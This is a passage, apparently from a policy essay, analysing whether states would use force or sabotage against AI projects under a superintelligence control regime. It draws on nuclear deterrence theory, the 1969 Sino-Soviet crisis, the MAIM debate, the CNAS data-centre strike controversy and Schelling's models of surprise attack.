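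Neither study provides much evidence about demands to give up a strategic technology. Most of the threats on Sechser and Fuhrmann's list involved smaller demands, and most of the targets had no nuclear weapons. A coalition that tried to compel China or Russia would be demanding more from a state better able to refuse, so I expect its chance of success would be below 20 percent.

### What an arsenal protects

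A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate. It doesn't take many. Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 warheads, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. On average five warheads survive, and the chance that none does is about 0.6 percent. Even if the attacker's chance against each warhead is 99 percent, at least one survives 63 percent of the time. (In practice the failures would not be independent. One hidden submarine might save a dozen warheads at once, or one broken communications link might disable them all.)

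Surviving warheads protect a state only if others believe it would use them. A threat to destroy American cities over the bombing of a data centre is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicide. Schelling argued that a government can deter an attacker without promising certain retaliation. It can put its forces on alert or hit a military base, starting a confrontation that neither side fully controls. The attacker then has to accept some risk of nuclear war, and even a small risk may be enough to deter it.

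How much risk of nuclear war an attacker will accept depends on what it fears, and in this respect a coalition against superintelligence would differ from any enemy a nuclear power has faced. Suppose the coalition's leaders think an AI project in a state outside the coalition has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Bombing the project would end that danger but carry a 15 percent chance of nuclear war, which they consider half as bad as extinction. They would bomb it, because the risk from bombing is equivalent to a 7.5 percent chance of extinction. They would hold back if they thought the project had only a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, or if bombing had only a 50 percent chance of stopping it. Nuclear weapons are therefore least likely to deter those who most fear the state's AI, unless they also doubt that an attack would work.

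The coalition's own nuclear weapons would very probably prevent an invasion of the United States or China, but nuclear weapons have often failed to prevent smaller attacks. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when Israel already had nuclear weapons. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian strategic bombers on their airfields. In each case, the attacker correctly judged that the target would not respond with nuclear weapons.

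Under the stability-instability paradox, which Glenn Snyder described in 1965, two nuclear-armed states that are both sure neither will start a nuclear war may feel safer fighting a limited one. In early 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied mountain posts near Kargil. India drove them out in a war that killed roughly a thousand soldiers, but kept its aircraft and troops on its side of the line.

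An outsider with nuclear weapons might reason as Pakistan did. It could sabotage a chip factory or an inspection satellite and rely on its arsenal to limit the retaliation. Coalition members without nuclear weapons would be more exposed, because their safety would depend on whether Washington or Beijing would risk a nuclear war for them. These members include the Netherlands, where ASML has factories, and South Korea and Japan, which have their own chip industries.

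### The Soviet threats to China in 1969

The border conflict between China and the Soviet Union tested whether each could deter the other. On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed, and killed about thirty of them. China had tested its first atomic bomb less than five years earlier and had few ways to deliver one. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, but they did not deter a much weaker state from striking first.

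Michael Gerson argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) that Mao meant the ambush as a warning. In August 1968 the Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia and claimed a right to intervene in socialist countries that left the common line. Mao had left that line years before and feared that China might be next. This closely resembles the case of an outsider that uses force because it expects a group of states to enforce their rules on it, although Mao chose a very small target.

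The Soviet leaders wanted China to negotiate about the border. They shelled the island on 15 March, sent more divisions to the region and proposed talks, but China refused. In August they turned to nuclear threats. A Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Later that month American newspapers reported that Moscow had raised the idea with other communist governments, and in September a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB discussed such an attack in a London newspaper.

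The threats seem to have worked. The two prime ministers met at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks began on 20 October. Just before the talks, China's leaders feared a surprise attack so much that they left the capital and dispersed nearly a million troops.

But Moscow demanded very little. China only had to negotiate, and it gave up no territory when it did. Moscow did not demand that China end its nuclear programme, which would have been the real parallel to demanding a halt on AI. China tested two more nuclear devices in late September, while the threats were at their height.

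It is hard to tell what kept Soviet leaders from carrying out the attack. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister favoured a massive nuclear strike, while a senior general warned that a limited one would not defeat a country of 800 million people. If his second-hand account is accurate, the size of China's population and army protected it more than its few bombs did. The Soviet Union also had no encouragement from the United States, as President Nixon had told his advisers that a Chinese defeat would harm American interests. In 1963, President Kennedy had sought Soviet cooperation against the same programme and had not received it. Under a regime led by both superpowers, other states would not have the protection that this lack of cooperation gave China.

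### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expected sabotage would not start one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

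The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres and power supplies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states would be ready to carry out such sabotage anyway, and want them to make it more predictable. They suggest that governments discuss which projects they would not tolerate, build unfortified data centres far from cities, and develop ways to inspect one another's work.

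The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two work differently. MAD is a nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A rival's bid for AI dominance |
| Timing | After the attack | Before the rival succeeds |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's country | Disables an AI project |
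| Chance that it works | Very high | Unknown |
| What each side must leave vulnerable | Its population | Its data centres |

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes MAIM as preemption and compares it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. But MAIM is prevention, because no attack is imminent. The comparison also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, nuclear retaliation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

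Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the dispute into three claims, using the example of a United States that is ahead of China. The first is that China would expect an American superintelligence to take away nearly all its power. The second is that China would then be willing to carry out attacks that delay the American project by at least six months. The third is that the United States would back down in response instead of risking a world war.

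### Would the rival expect to lose everything?

The argument for the first claim relies on what Hendrycks and his colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Even a small lead could then grow very quickly. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reply that progress may stay gradual, and that China could steal the leading model and keep up. Like Fearon, they think a nuclear-armed country could probably keep a second-strike capability even if it fell behind in AI.

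Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a gap of a few months between two countries tells us little about what would happen once machines did the research. That is a fair reply about speed, but it does not address the nuclear point. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten the existence of the United States, partly because of the US nuclear deterrent. China could make the same argument about its own survival, though somewhat less confidently because its arsenal is smaller.

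This is a problem for MAIM. A nuclear-armed rival has much less reason to attack data centres if nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. Its reason to attack is strongest if it expects its arsenal to become useless, but then it also has a reason to act while the arsenal still works. Delaney gives the first claim about a 70 percent chance of being true, mainly because he expects Chinese officials to understand AI much better in the coming years.

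### Could it see the line, and would it attack?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals could not watch one another well enough for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. A breakthrough might also come faster than governments can interpret the evidence, and there are a dozen or more frontier laboratories to watch in the United States alone. Finally, a spy checking on a rival's progress looks exactly like one stealing its secrets.

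Poor information could lead a state to miss a real bid for dominance or to sabotage a harmless project. Arnold imagines China buying chips for a national cloud service and American analysts wrongly concluding that it has started a race to superintelligence.

Such mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that one large project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and that analysts flag 90 percent of the real bids and 10 percent of the other projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so about two thirds of the flagged projects would be harmless.

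Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangerous, but blame the race itself. They argue that without agreed limits, frightened governments would attack early and on worse evidence. Another critic, David Abecassis, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that by most projections it would take months to years.

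Wildeford and Delaney make the related objection that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. A country could add computing power gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a red line, and add that deterrence can work without a precise one. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could lead to a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid.

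I think the power-grid example is weaker than it looks. A government gives up little by staying well away from that line, since it only has to avoid attacking power grids. But a country that develops AI approaches the line through ordinary business, and its companies earn more the closer they get. Hendrycks and Khoja's ladder is a better answer, since a small cyberattack could show where the line is before anyone launches a missile. That works only if the victim notices the attack, identifies who did it and understands why.

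Delaney thinks the second claim is about 60 percent likely to be true. He thinks the logic of sabotage is strong, but that Chinese leaders might find it hard to break with the rules of international conduct, which treat training a model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. He adds that they would find it easier if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

### Would the leader give way?

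Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A government that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, while one that defies it loses the project only if the sabotage succeeds, so a government might as well continue.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, *s* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *X* any further harm that the sabotage and its aftermath cause. Giving up is worth 0. Racing is worth (1 − *s*)*V* − *sX*, so the threat deters only if

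*X* > *V*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

If *V* is 10 and sabotage works 90 percent of the time, the further harm must exceed about 1.1. If sabotage works half the time, the harm must exceed 10, the value of the whole prize. Under mutual assured destruction, the equivalent of *X* is the loss of the country, so the exact chance hardly matters.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that *s* is high. The victim could rebuild its data centres, put them underground or spread training over many sites. They also point out that the saboteur might be deterred. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be far more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

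Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage does not depend on surviving a first strike or on the victim knowing who was responsible, so critics should not judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation. Data centres are so large and hot that their owners cannot easily hide them underground. Even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to talk would reveal its intentions and make its rivals feel justified in going further.

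The reply partly answers the objection about certainty, because protection and delay make racing less attractive. But most of the added disincentive would have to come from the threat to escalate, which between nuclear powers ultimately means a growing risk of nuclear war. MAIM would then depend on the same uncertain threats that nuclear powers already make, but over an activity that most people still consider legitimate.

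Delaney also gives the third claim about 60 percent, because he thinks the American public would care much more about avoiding a war than about dominating China. Multiplying 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 gives a chance of about 25 percent that threats and sabotage would hold back an American project. The result is sensitive to his guesses, ranging from 15 percent if each is ten points lower to 39 percent if each is ten points higher.

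### Whether to want it

Delaney stresses that whether governments should encourage MAIM is a separate question. The answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely a hurried project is to lose control of its AI, and how much worse a future dominated by one country would be than a shared one. Someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want data centres in remote places, with security loose enough for foreign spies to see inside. A supporter of the race should want them in populated areas with tight security, and a threat of severe retaliation for sabotage.

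Mueller has since proposed a different course with David Frelinger. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever new weapons its adversaries develop, instead of trying to win the race or restrict it. A more resilient industry would be harder to sabotage, which would help a country that fears attack but hinder anyone who relies on MAIM.

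Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could lead to a control regime, because rivals would accept a halt only if they could detect and stop cheating, and the ability to sabotage would let them enforce the halt. But they warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Delaney agrees that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot compete in AI any other way. A halt that bound the leaders would remove much of that motive, while an unrestricted race between well-defended American and Chinese projects would strengthen it.

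### Talk of striking Chinese data centres

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, which discusses using force to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the paper, is a former national security official in the Obama White House. He recommends that officials rehearse how Washington could block a Chinese AGI project and when it might act. He also wants the United States to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first, and to open diplomatic channels with China on AI.

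In the summary and recommendations, Stokes does not mention military strikes and rejects the assumption that would best justify them, that AGI would automatically bring either country geopolitical dominance. Stokes argues that a country would first have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail.

Press accounts focused on a few passages elsewhere in the report. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a lagging state could use infiltrators or cyberattacks to sabotage the leader's systems, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. A French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes his judgement that military strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

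Stokes went further at an online event in early September. According to 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese report, he said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to decide on extreme measures. The measures he discussed ranged from diplomacy to strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI. He acknowledged that such strikes could lead to full-scale war between the United States and China. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that attacking data centres over what China might use them for would be reckless.

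So Stokes asked the government to study strikes but did not recommend carrying one out. Later coverage blurred this distinction. In *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) wrote that the think tank had openly discussed strikes, but wrote in the headline that it had proposed an attack.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accused CNAS of openly advocating strikes. Hu (2026), in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war and hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States itself. He suggested using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads against the targets in the United States. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

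Hu said he was writing as a retired journalist, and that officials in neither country discuss such scenarios in public. His column therefore does not show what the Chinese government would do. He also said he wanted to prevent a war by making Americans afraid to start one.

His reasoning is close to Schelling's. He thinks Washington might risk a strike if it expected China not to hit back. Washington could plausibly expect that, because few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over a data centre. A threat to fire a conventional missile at the American mainland is more believable, but carrying it out would be very dangerous, because American commanders would see an intercontinental missile coming and could not be sure whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

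## Crisis instability: when each side fears being struck first

American commanders who saw a Chinese missile coming might launch their own before it landed, fearing they could not do so afterwards. Such fear can start a war that neither government wants, even if the balance of power between them is steady.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational governments could frighten each other into war. He compared them to an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet in the house at night. Both might prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each knows the other may shoot out of fear and so has a reason to shoot first.

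This fear differs from the preventive motive, which comes from the commitment problem.

| | Preventive motive | Reciprocal fear |
|---|---|---|
| What leaders fear | Being weaker in some years' time | An attack within days or hours |
| What causes it | A shift in power | An advantage to whoever strikes first |
| Who may attack | The state that expects to decline | Either side |
| Whether talking helps | Little, because later promises are not binding | Often, if each can show that it is not about to attack |

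A control regime could make a state fear both long-term decline and imminent attack. A state that has lost its supply of chips may fear being weaker in five years. If the coalition enforcing the controls then moves bombers to nearby bases, the state may also fear being attacked that night.

### The point at which a state strikes

Suppose that a state loses *F* if it strikes first, *S* if its rival does, and nothing if neither attacks. If its leaders think the rival will attack with probability *p*, waiting costs them *pS* on average. They strike if that is more than *F*, which means that

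*p* > *F*/*S*.

If *S* is 10 and *F* is 6, they strike only if they think an attack is more than 60 percent likely. If *F* is 2, they strike at anything above 20 percent. The threshold falls when striking first protects the attacker better, even if neither government has become more hostile. In 1967 Israel and Egypt each had aircraft that could destroy the other's on the ground, so the side that attacked first would lose far less.

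The rule assumes that a state loses the same amount by striking first whether or not its rival was going to attack. A more general rule in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) compares two mistakes, attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful and failing to attack one that was about to strike. A state attacks if the odds that its rival will attack, *p*/(1 − *p*), are greater than the added loss from the first mistake divided by the added loss from the second. In the simple model these added losses are *F* and *S* − *F*. If *F* is 6 and *S* is 10, the odds must exceed 6 to 4, which is again a probability of 60 percent.

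### Whether fear feeds on itself

Schelling modeled two governments that calculate carefully, each with a known chance of attacking when it should not, through error or malice. He found that the danger of attack either stayed at its original level or jumped straight to certainty, rather than spiraling upward, as one might expect, with each side's fear feeding the other's.

Suppose each of two states has a 15 percent chance of attacking for no good reason, and each would strike if it thought the other more than 20 percent likely to attack. Neither strikes, because each can see that the other has no reason to strike in self-defence, so the risk stays at 15 percent. If just one state's chance rises to 25 percent, that is enough to start a war, because its rival strikes to protect itself and the first state, foreseeing this, tries to strike too.

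Schelling also let the two sides take turns, with a small chance of an unreasonable attack at each turn, so the risk accumulates. A 2 percent risk each month comes to 19.9 percent over eleven months and 21.5 percent over twelve. A state with a threshold of 20 percent would therefore tolerate an eleven-month confrontation but attack at once if it expected the confrontation to last a year. This is a problem for a control regime meant to last decades, unless the monthly risk falls or neither side gains much by striking first.

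Real leaders may be less composed, and Schelling showed that the spiral does appear among people who shoot from nervousness. Suppose each side's chance of shooting is 5 percent plus half of the other's chance. Both chances settle at 10 percent. If each side instead adds nine tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 50 percent, even though each side's original inclination to shoot is still 5 percent.

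He thought imperfect warning systems could produce something similar even among calm people. Suppose a system detects 95 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no attack. If leaders thought an attack 1 percent likely before the alarm sounded, they should think it about 16 percent likely afterwards. If a crisis had already raised their estimate to 2 percent, the alarm would raise it to 28 percent. A government willing to go to war at 20 percent would ignore the alarm in the first case but attack in the second. A rival that knew this would have to worry about false alarms in that government's warning system.

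Preparations for defence can look like preparations for attack. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* reprinted in *The worst military confrontation* (2026), Schelling describes how railways and army reserves made mobilisation hard to stop in 1914. Governments prepared for war by taking the same steps they would have taken to start one.

In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation that he helped organise with American and Chinese participants. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A simulation cannot show how real leaders would behave, but these players misread each other even with no war at stake.

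### Why a disarmed world can be unstable

Taking weapons away does not necessarily remove the advantage of striking first. Schelling pointed out that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual advice on limiting missiles. Suppose that an attack would destroy 90 percent of a missile force of any size, and that a state needs ten surviving missiles to retaliate effectively. With 100 missiles, the state is safe because ten would survive. A treaty that cut both sides to 50 would leave it with only five after an attack, and its rival would have less to fear from striking first.

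Thomas Schelling applied this argument to a fully disarmed world in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" (1962). Even if governments destroy every weapon, people will still know how to build them, so countries could rearm, at various speeds. Whether such a world is stable depends on how much a country would gain from a head start in rearming.

When several former American officials began to campaign for nuclear abolition, Schelling (2009) complained in *A world without nuclear weapons?* that hardly anyone had asked why such a world would be safer. The world of 1939 had no nuclear weapons, and within six years one of the countries at war had invented, built and used them. The United States had taken about five years to make two bombs. Schelling thought India, which had since learned how, might need only a few weeks.

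In his account, when a major war breaks out or looks likely, every responsible government races to rearm because it has to assume that others will. The first to get a few bombs could, in self-defence, use them on the other side's laboratories and stores while building more. For the same reason, it could demand surrender, or threaten a nuclear attack unless its rivals let its inspectors in to dismantle whatever they find. Governments would foresee this and keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans", with targets chosen and drills rehearsed, and he wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis".

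A small lead matters much more in a disarmed world. If two countries each need 60 days to make a bomb and one starts ten days early, it is the only nuclear power on earth for ten days. A ten-day lead in making another warhead gives a country no advantage if both sides already have hundreds of well-hidden ones.

The usual reply is that inspections give warning. If inspectors notice the work on its third day and the other country starts at once, the lead shrinks from ten days to three. Countries that disarm can also dismantle their plants, so that building a bomb takes a year and other governments have time to try responses other than bombing. Jonathan Schell went further in *The Abolition* (1984), arguing that the ability to rebuild could itself deter, because a country that cheated would know that its victims could soon have bombs too.

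Schelling accepted that former nuclear powers might deter one another by making it known that they would respond to any rearmament immediately. He even imagined a crash "rearmament agreement", under which all sides would inspect one another as they built small arsenals together. But he had little faith in inspection, because enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. He thought only the fear of a whistle-blower could make a government's success in hiding it uncertain.

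### A halt to AI

A halt to superintelligence development would face the same basic difficulty. Researchers would remember their methods, and under most proposals members would keep their chips. If the agreement broke down, each member might hurry to restart and might want to stop the others from building superintelligence first.

Superintelligence would be much harder than plutonium to make in secret, at least while training needs large data centres. Warning time also depends on how long it takes to build. If a country restarting its research needed 24 months to build a superintelligence, and inspectors caught it after three, its rivals would have 21 months to protest, impose sanctions or restart their own work. If better algorithms cut the build time to six months and made the work easier to hide, so that detection took five, the rivals would have one month. A regime that controlled chips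 but not research could therefore lose most of its warning time without anybody breaking the rules on chips.

The other major difference is that states would keep their armies and nuclear weapons. In Schelling's disarmed world, the first country to rearm faces enemies that cannot hit back, whereas the first to restart AI research would face enemies with missiles, and its lead would not make it safe until it had built an AI that could defeat those missiles. This makes a halt to AI considerably more stable than nuclear abolition, provided AI just short of superintelligence does not already threaten other countries' arsenals.

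Some advocates of disarmament want to remove warheads from missiles and store them under international supervision. Schelling feared that this would give an enemy more ways to disable the force, since it could destroy the missile, the warhead or the link between them. Central storage would also put many warheads in a few places, and inspection would reveal where those places were. The MIRI agreement would create a similar risk for AI by moving all large groups of chips into declared buildings. That would make a secret restart harder, but if the agreement broke down, each side would know where the other's computing power was.

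### How far AI rewards the first strike

Writers on AI often conflate the advantage of building a superintelligence first with the advantage of attacking first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is about building first. It contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives as long as its threat to retaliate is credible. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more reason both sides have to hold back. In the paper's model of the race, whoever comes second is completely dominated and cannot retaliate. Waiting then does not reduce the risk of catastrophe, so even a very large possible disaster does not persuade a state to wait.

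If the assumption of total domination is right, that explains well why states might rush. Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive is a reason to doubt the assumption. In any case, a state in such a race has a preventive motive rather than a reciprocal fear of being struck first, because it fears the rival's later success.

The advantage of striking first looks small when the targets are data centres, because they are not weapons and destroying them leaves the victim's missiles intact. If a war between two nuclear powers would do each side 10 units of harm when its rival starts it and 9 when it starts the war itself, neither should strike unless it is more than 90 percent sure that an attack is coming. This threshold would fall sharply if a government believed that AI could find and destroy the other side's nuclear forces. It would also fall if armies came to depend so heavily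 on AI that losing their computers would cripple them.

Rendall and colleagues describe ways in which AI could make such beliefs more common or more dangerous. Hackers might compromise one side's systems without its knowledge before a confrontation, so that both sides expected to win. AI could also shorten the time for decisions. A weak state losing ground might then be tempted to let machines decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Rendall and colleagues grant that AI might make more rational decisions than people. But a machine can miss something a person would grasp at once, and an enemy might learn to manipulate it.

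Even in the simplest of Root's game models of the United States and China, both sides sabotage each other in equilibrium, although cooperation would give both the most economic growth. Adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes further destabilizes the rivalry. The result depends on the payoffs he chose, but it shows that two governments could attack each other's projects without either preferring that outcome.

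In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr applies Schelling's point to MAIM. He argues that Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM would make first strikes the normal way to enforce limits. With no obvious threshold for attack, each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". A state close to success would also want to finish before its rival could act.

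Mazarr considers the danger fairly low if governments do not adopt MAIM. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give either side a reason to strike. He also thinks neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden decisive defeat, though he admits that could change quickly. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, worries that gradual progress gives leaders more room to miscalculate, because nobody can tell how close a rival is. She suggests that faster progress might make the situation clearer and therefore safer.

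*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) gives a little evidence of how beliefs about AGI may affect decisions in a crisis. In the RAND exercise sessions it describes, participants advised an American president during an imagined crisis over AGI. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response.

### How much time an attack would buy

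A first strike is tempting only if it would achieve something. A 2026 quantitative model estimates how long attacks on computing hardware would delay superintelligence in the United States or China.

The model starts from forecasts of the world's computing power. China's share is about 14 percent at first and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack. Better algorithms let the same chips achieve more each year, and more computing power speeds up the search for better algorithms. In the model, the victim keeps racing after the attack and builds everything it had planned. The scenarios range from a limited attack, through a broader one, to a campaign that continues indefinitely.

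Even large attacks delayed superintelligence by only about one to five years. When the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was at most three years in every scenario. The delays are short mostly because new construction soon outweighs what the attack destroyed. Suppose a country has one unit of computing power and is on course to double it every year. An attack destroys 90 percent, but construction goes on as planned. After a year the country has 1.1 units, more than it had before the attack. After two years it has 3.1 units instead of 4, which puts it less than five months behind schedule.

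In the model, the victim's government can also seize 90 percent of the surviving chips and give them to the leading laboratory, which stops serving customers and does only research. This nearly cancels the effect of the broader one-off attack. After some limited attacks, the laboratory has more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

The model probably underestimates the delays because it assumes the victim keeps building data centres after an attack. Investors and insurers might well refuse to pay for new ones, and the government would have to decide whether to replace their money. The model also covers only computing hardware. Its estimates depend heavily on the assumption that AI will speed up its own development. If progress were slower, a lost year of computing might matter for longer.

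An attack achieves the most when it comes early, before the victim has installed much computing power. But at that stage the attacker has little evidence that the project will, or even could, lead to superintelligence. By the time the evidence is strong, most of the computing power the project needs is already in place.

Suppose that an early attack would delay a project by four years and a late one by one year. Analysts put the chance that the project is a real threat at 10 percent early on and 80 percent later. The early attack then delays a real threat by 0.4 years on average and the late one by 0.8, so a cautious government waits, even though its attack will be only a quarter as effective. Waiting also makes it far less likely to start a war over a project that is not a threat. Bas and Coe found the same tendency with nuclear programmes.

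The time gained by an attack would be worth less than it seems. If the attacker feared domination, the attack would give its rival a good reason to dominate it. If the attacker feared a loss of control over superintelligence, it would want the rival to spend the extra years on safety, but the rival would be more likely to put its project under military control and speed it up. The modeller concludes that governments could not rely on physical attacks to hold off superintelligence indefinitely, and that milder pressure deserves more study. Such attacks would be even harder for China than for the United States, because China would have more to destroy, fewer ways to reach it, and its own chip supplies to lose.

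These results are mildly reassuring about crises, because an attack that delays a rival by only a year or two and leaves it able to retaliate brings little benefit for the risk. But a government could still see reason to attack if it expected its rival to win within months and thought that one more year would let it catch up.

### Attacks to prevent a monopoly and attacks to keep one

Burdette and Demelash asked directly whether the race for AGI could lead to a preventive war. Their RAND study, later retitled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines four variables:

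1. how power is expected to shift;
2. how well each way of stopping the shift would work;
3. what each would cost;
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway, including conflict over excessive demands that it might make once it is stronger.

The study applied these conditions to three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, because all of them must hold at once. Leaders must expect a decisive and permanent loss to an enemy intent on destroying them, and must also believe that they can prevent it by force without setting off a general war that would be just as ruinous. The study is a structured judgement and gives no numerical estimate of the risk.

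The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first. It is lower if new AI takes years to spread through an economy and an army, because a country that is behind has time to catch up. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *Import AI 430* that people who advise governments face a dilemma, because the leaders who understand how powerful AI may become are also the most likely to attack over it. Keeping leaders ignorant would not reliably solve this, since they might learn the truth suddenly, in the middle of a crisis.

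RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of another RAND paper, says that uncertainty about what AGI will do may strengthen the pressure to act. That uncertainty may also discourage leaders from taking enormous risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

Burdette and Demelash's most useful finding for a control regime is that, as mentioned earlier, a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Their variables may explain why. A state trying to prevent a monopoly must face a rival at full strength and stop a project that is ahead of its own, before anyone knows whether AGI will be worth a war. A state that already has AGI knows what AGI can do and has only to stop a project that is behind, and its AI may help it attack accurately and limit the retaliation.

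A coalition that bans a technology for others but keeps it for itself would be in the second, more dangerous position, and the states outside would know it. The United States did not attack to keep its atomic monopoly, but it had too few bombs to protect western Europe. A coalition with a superintelligence might expect to be much better defended.

In the threshold model, the coalition's strength could endanger both sides. Suppose that either side would lose 10 if it were struck first. An outsider that struck first would still lose 6, but the coalition, with its better AI, would lose only 2. If the coalition thought an attack by the outsider was 25 percent likely, it would strike. The outsider would foresee this and try to strike first, although it would otherwise have waited until it thought an attack by the coalition was 60 percent likely.

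A coalition that gave up superintelligence along with everyone else would have no monopoly to protect. Its members might still attack a secret project that they thought could kill everyone, but they would be less willing to do so without the extra protection that a superintelligence could give them.

Schelling concluded that when one side's ability to surprise the other frightens both, the stronger state may gain by visibly reducing that ability or by paying for a better warning system for its rival. He compared the two states to business partners who do not quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, where if one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

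## How a regime could be designed to lower the risk of attack

In Schelling's example, a business partner buys the second padlock out of self-interest, because neither partner can relax until both are secure. A coalition has similar reasons to spend money and give up advantages so that outsiders fear it less. An outsider's leaders have a case for force only if they expect a large, fast loss, expect the coalition to exploit it, and think they can prevent it by force without unbearable harm to themselves. Undermining any one of these beliefs is enough to remove the case for force, but many remedies weaken one belief and strengthen another.

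### Slower controls and compensation

Introducing controls gradually slows an outsider's loss of power. In the simple model of preventive war, the outsider attacks if its chance of winning will drop from 0.6 to 0.3 in one year. If the chance instead falls by 0.05 a year for six years, with δ = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1 as before, the left side of the condition for war is 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.105 in the first year. That is just below the 0.11 on the right side, and it shrinks every year, so the outsider never attacks.

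This peace is expensive, because each year the coalition has to compensate the outsider for the bargaining power it is about to lose.

| Year | Outsider's chance of winning | Share that would satisfy it if power were steady | Share that keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
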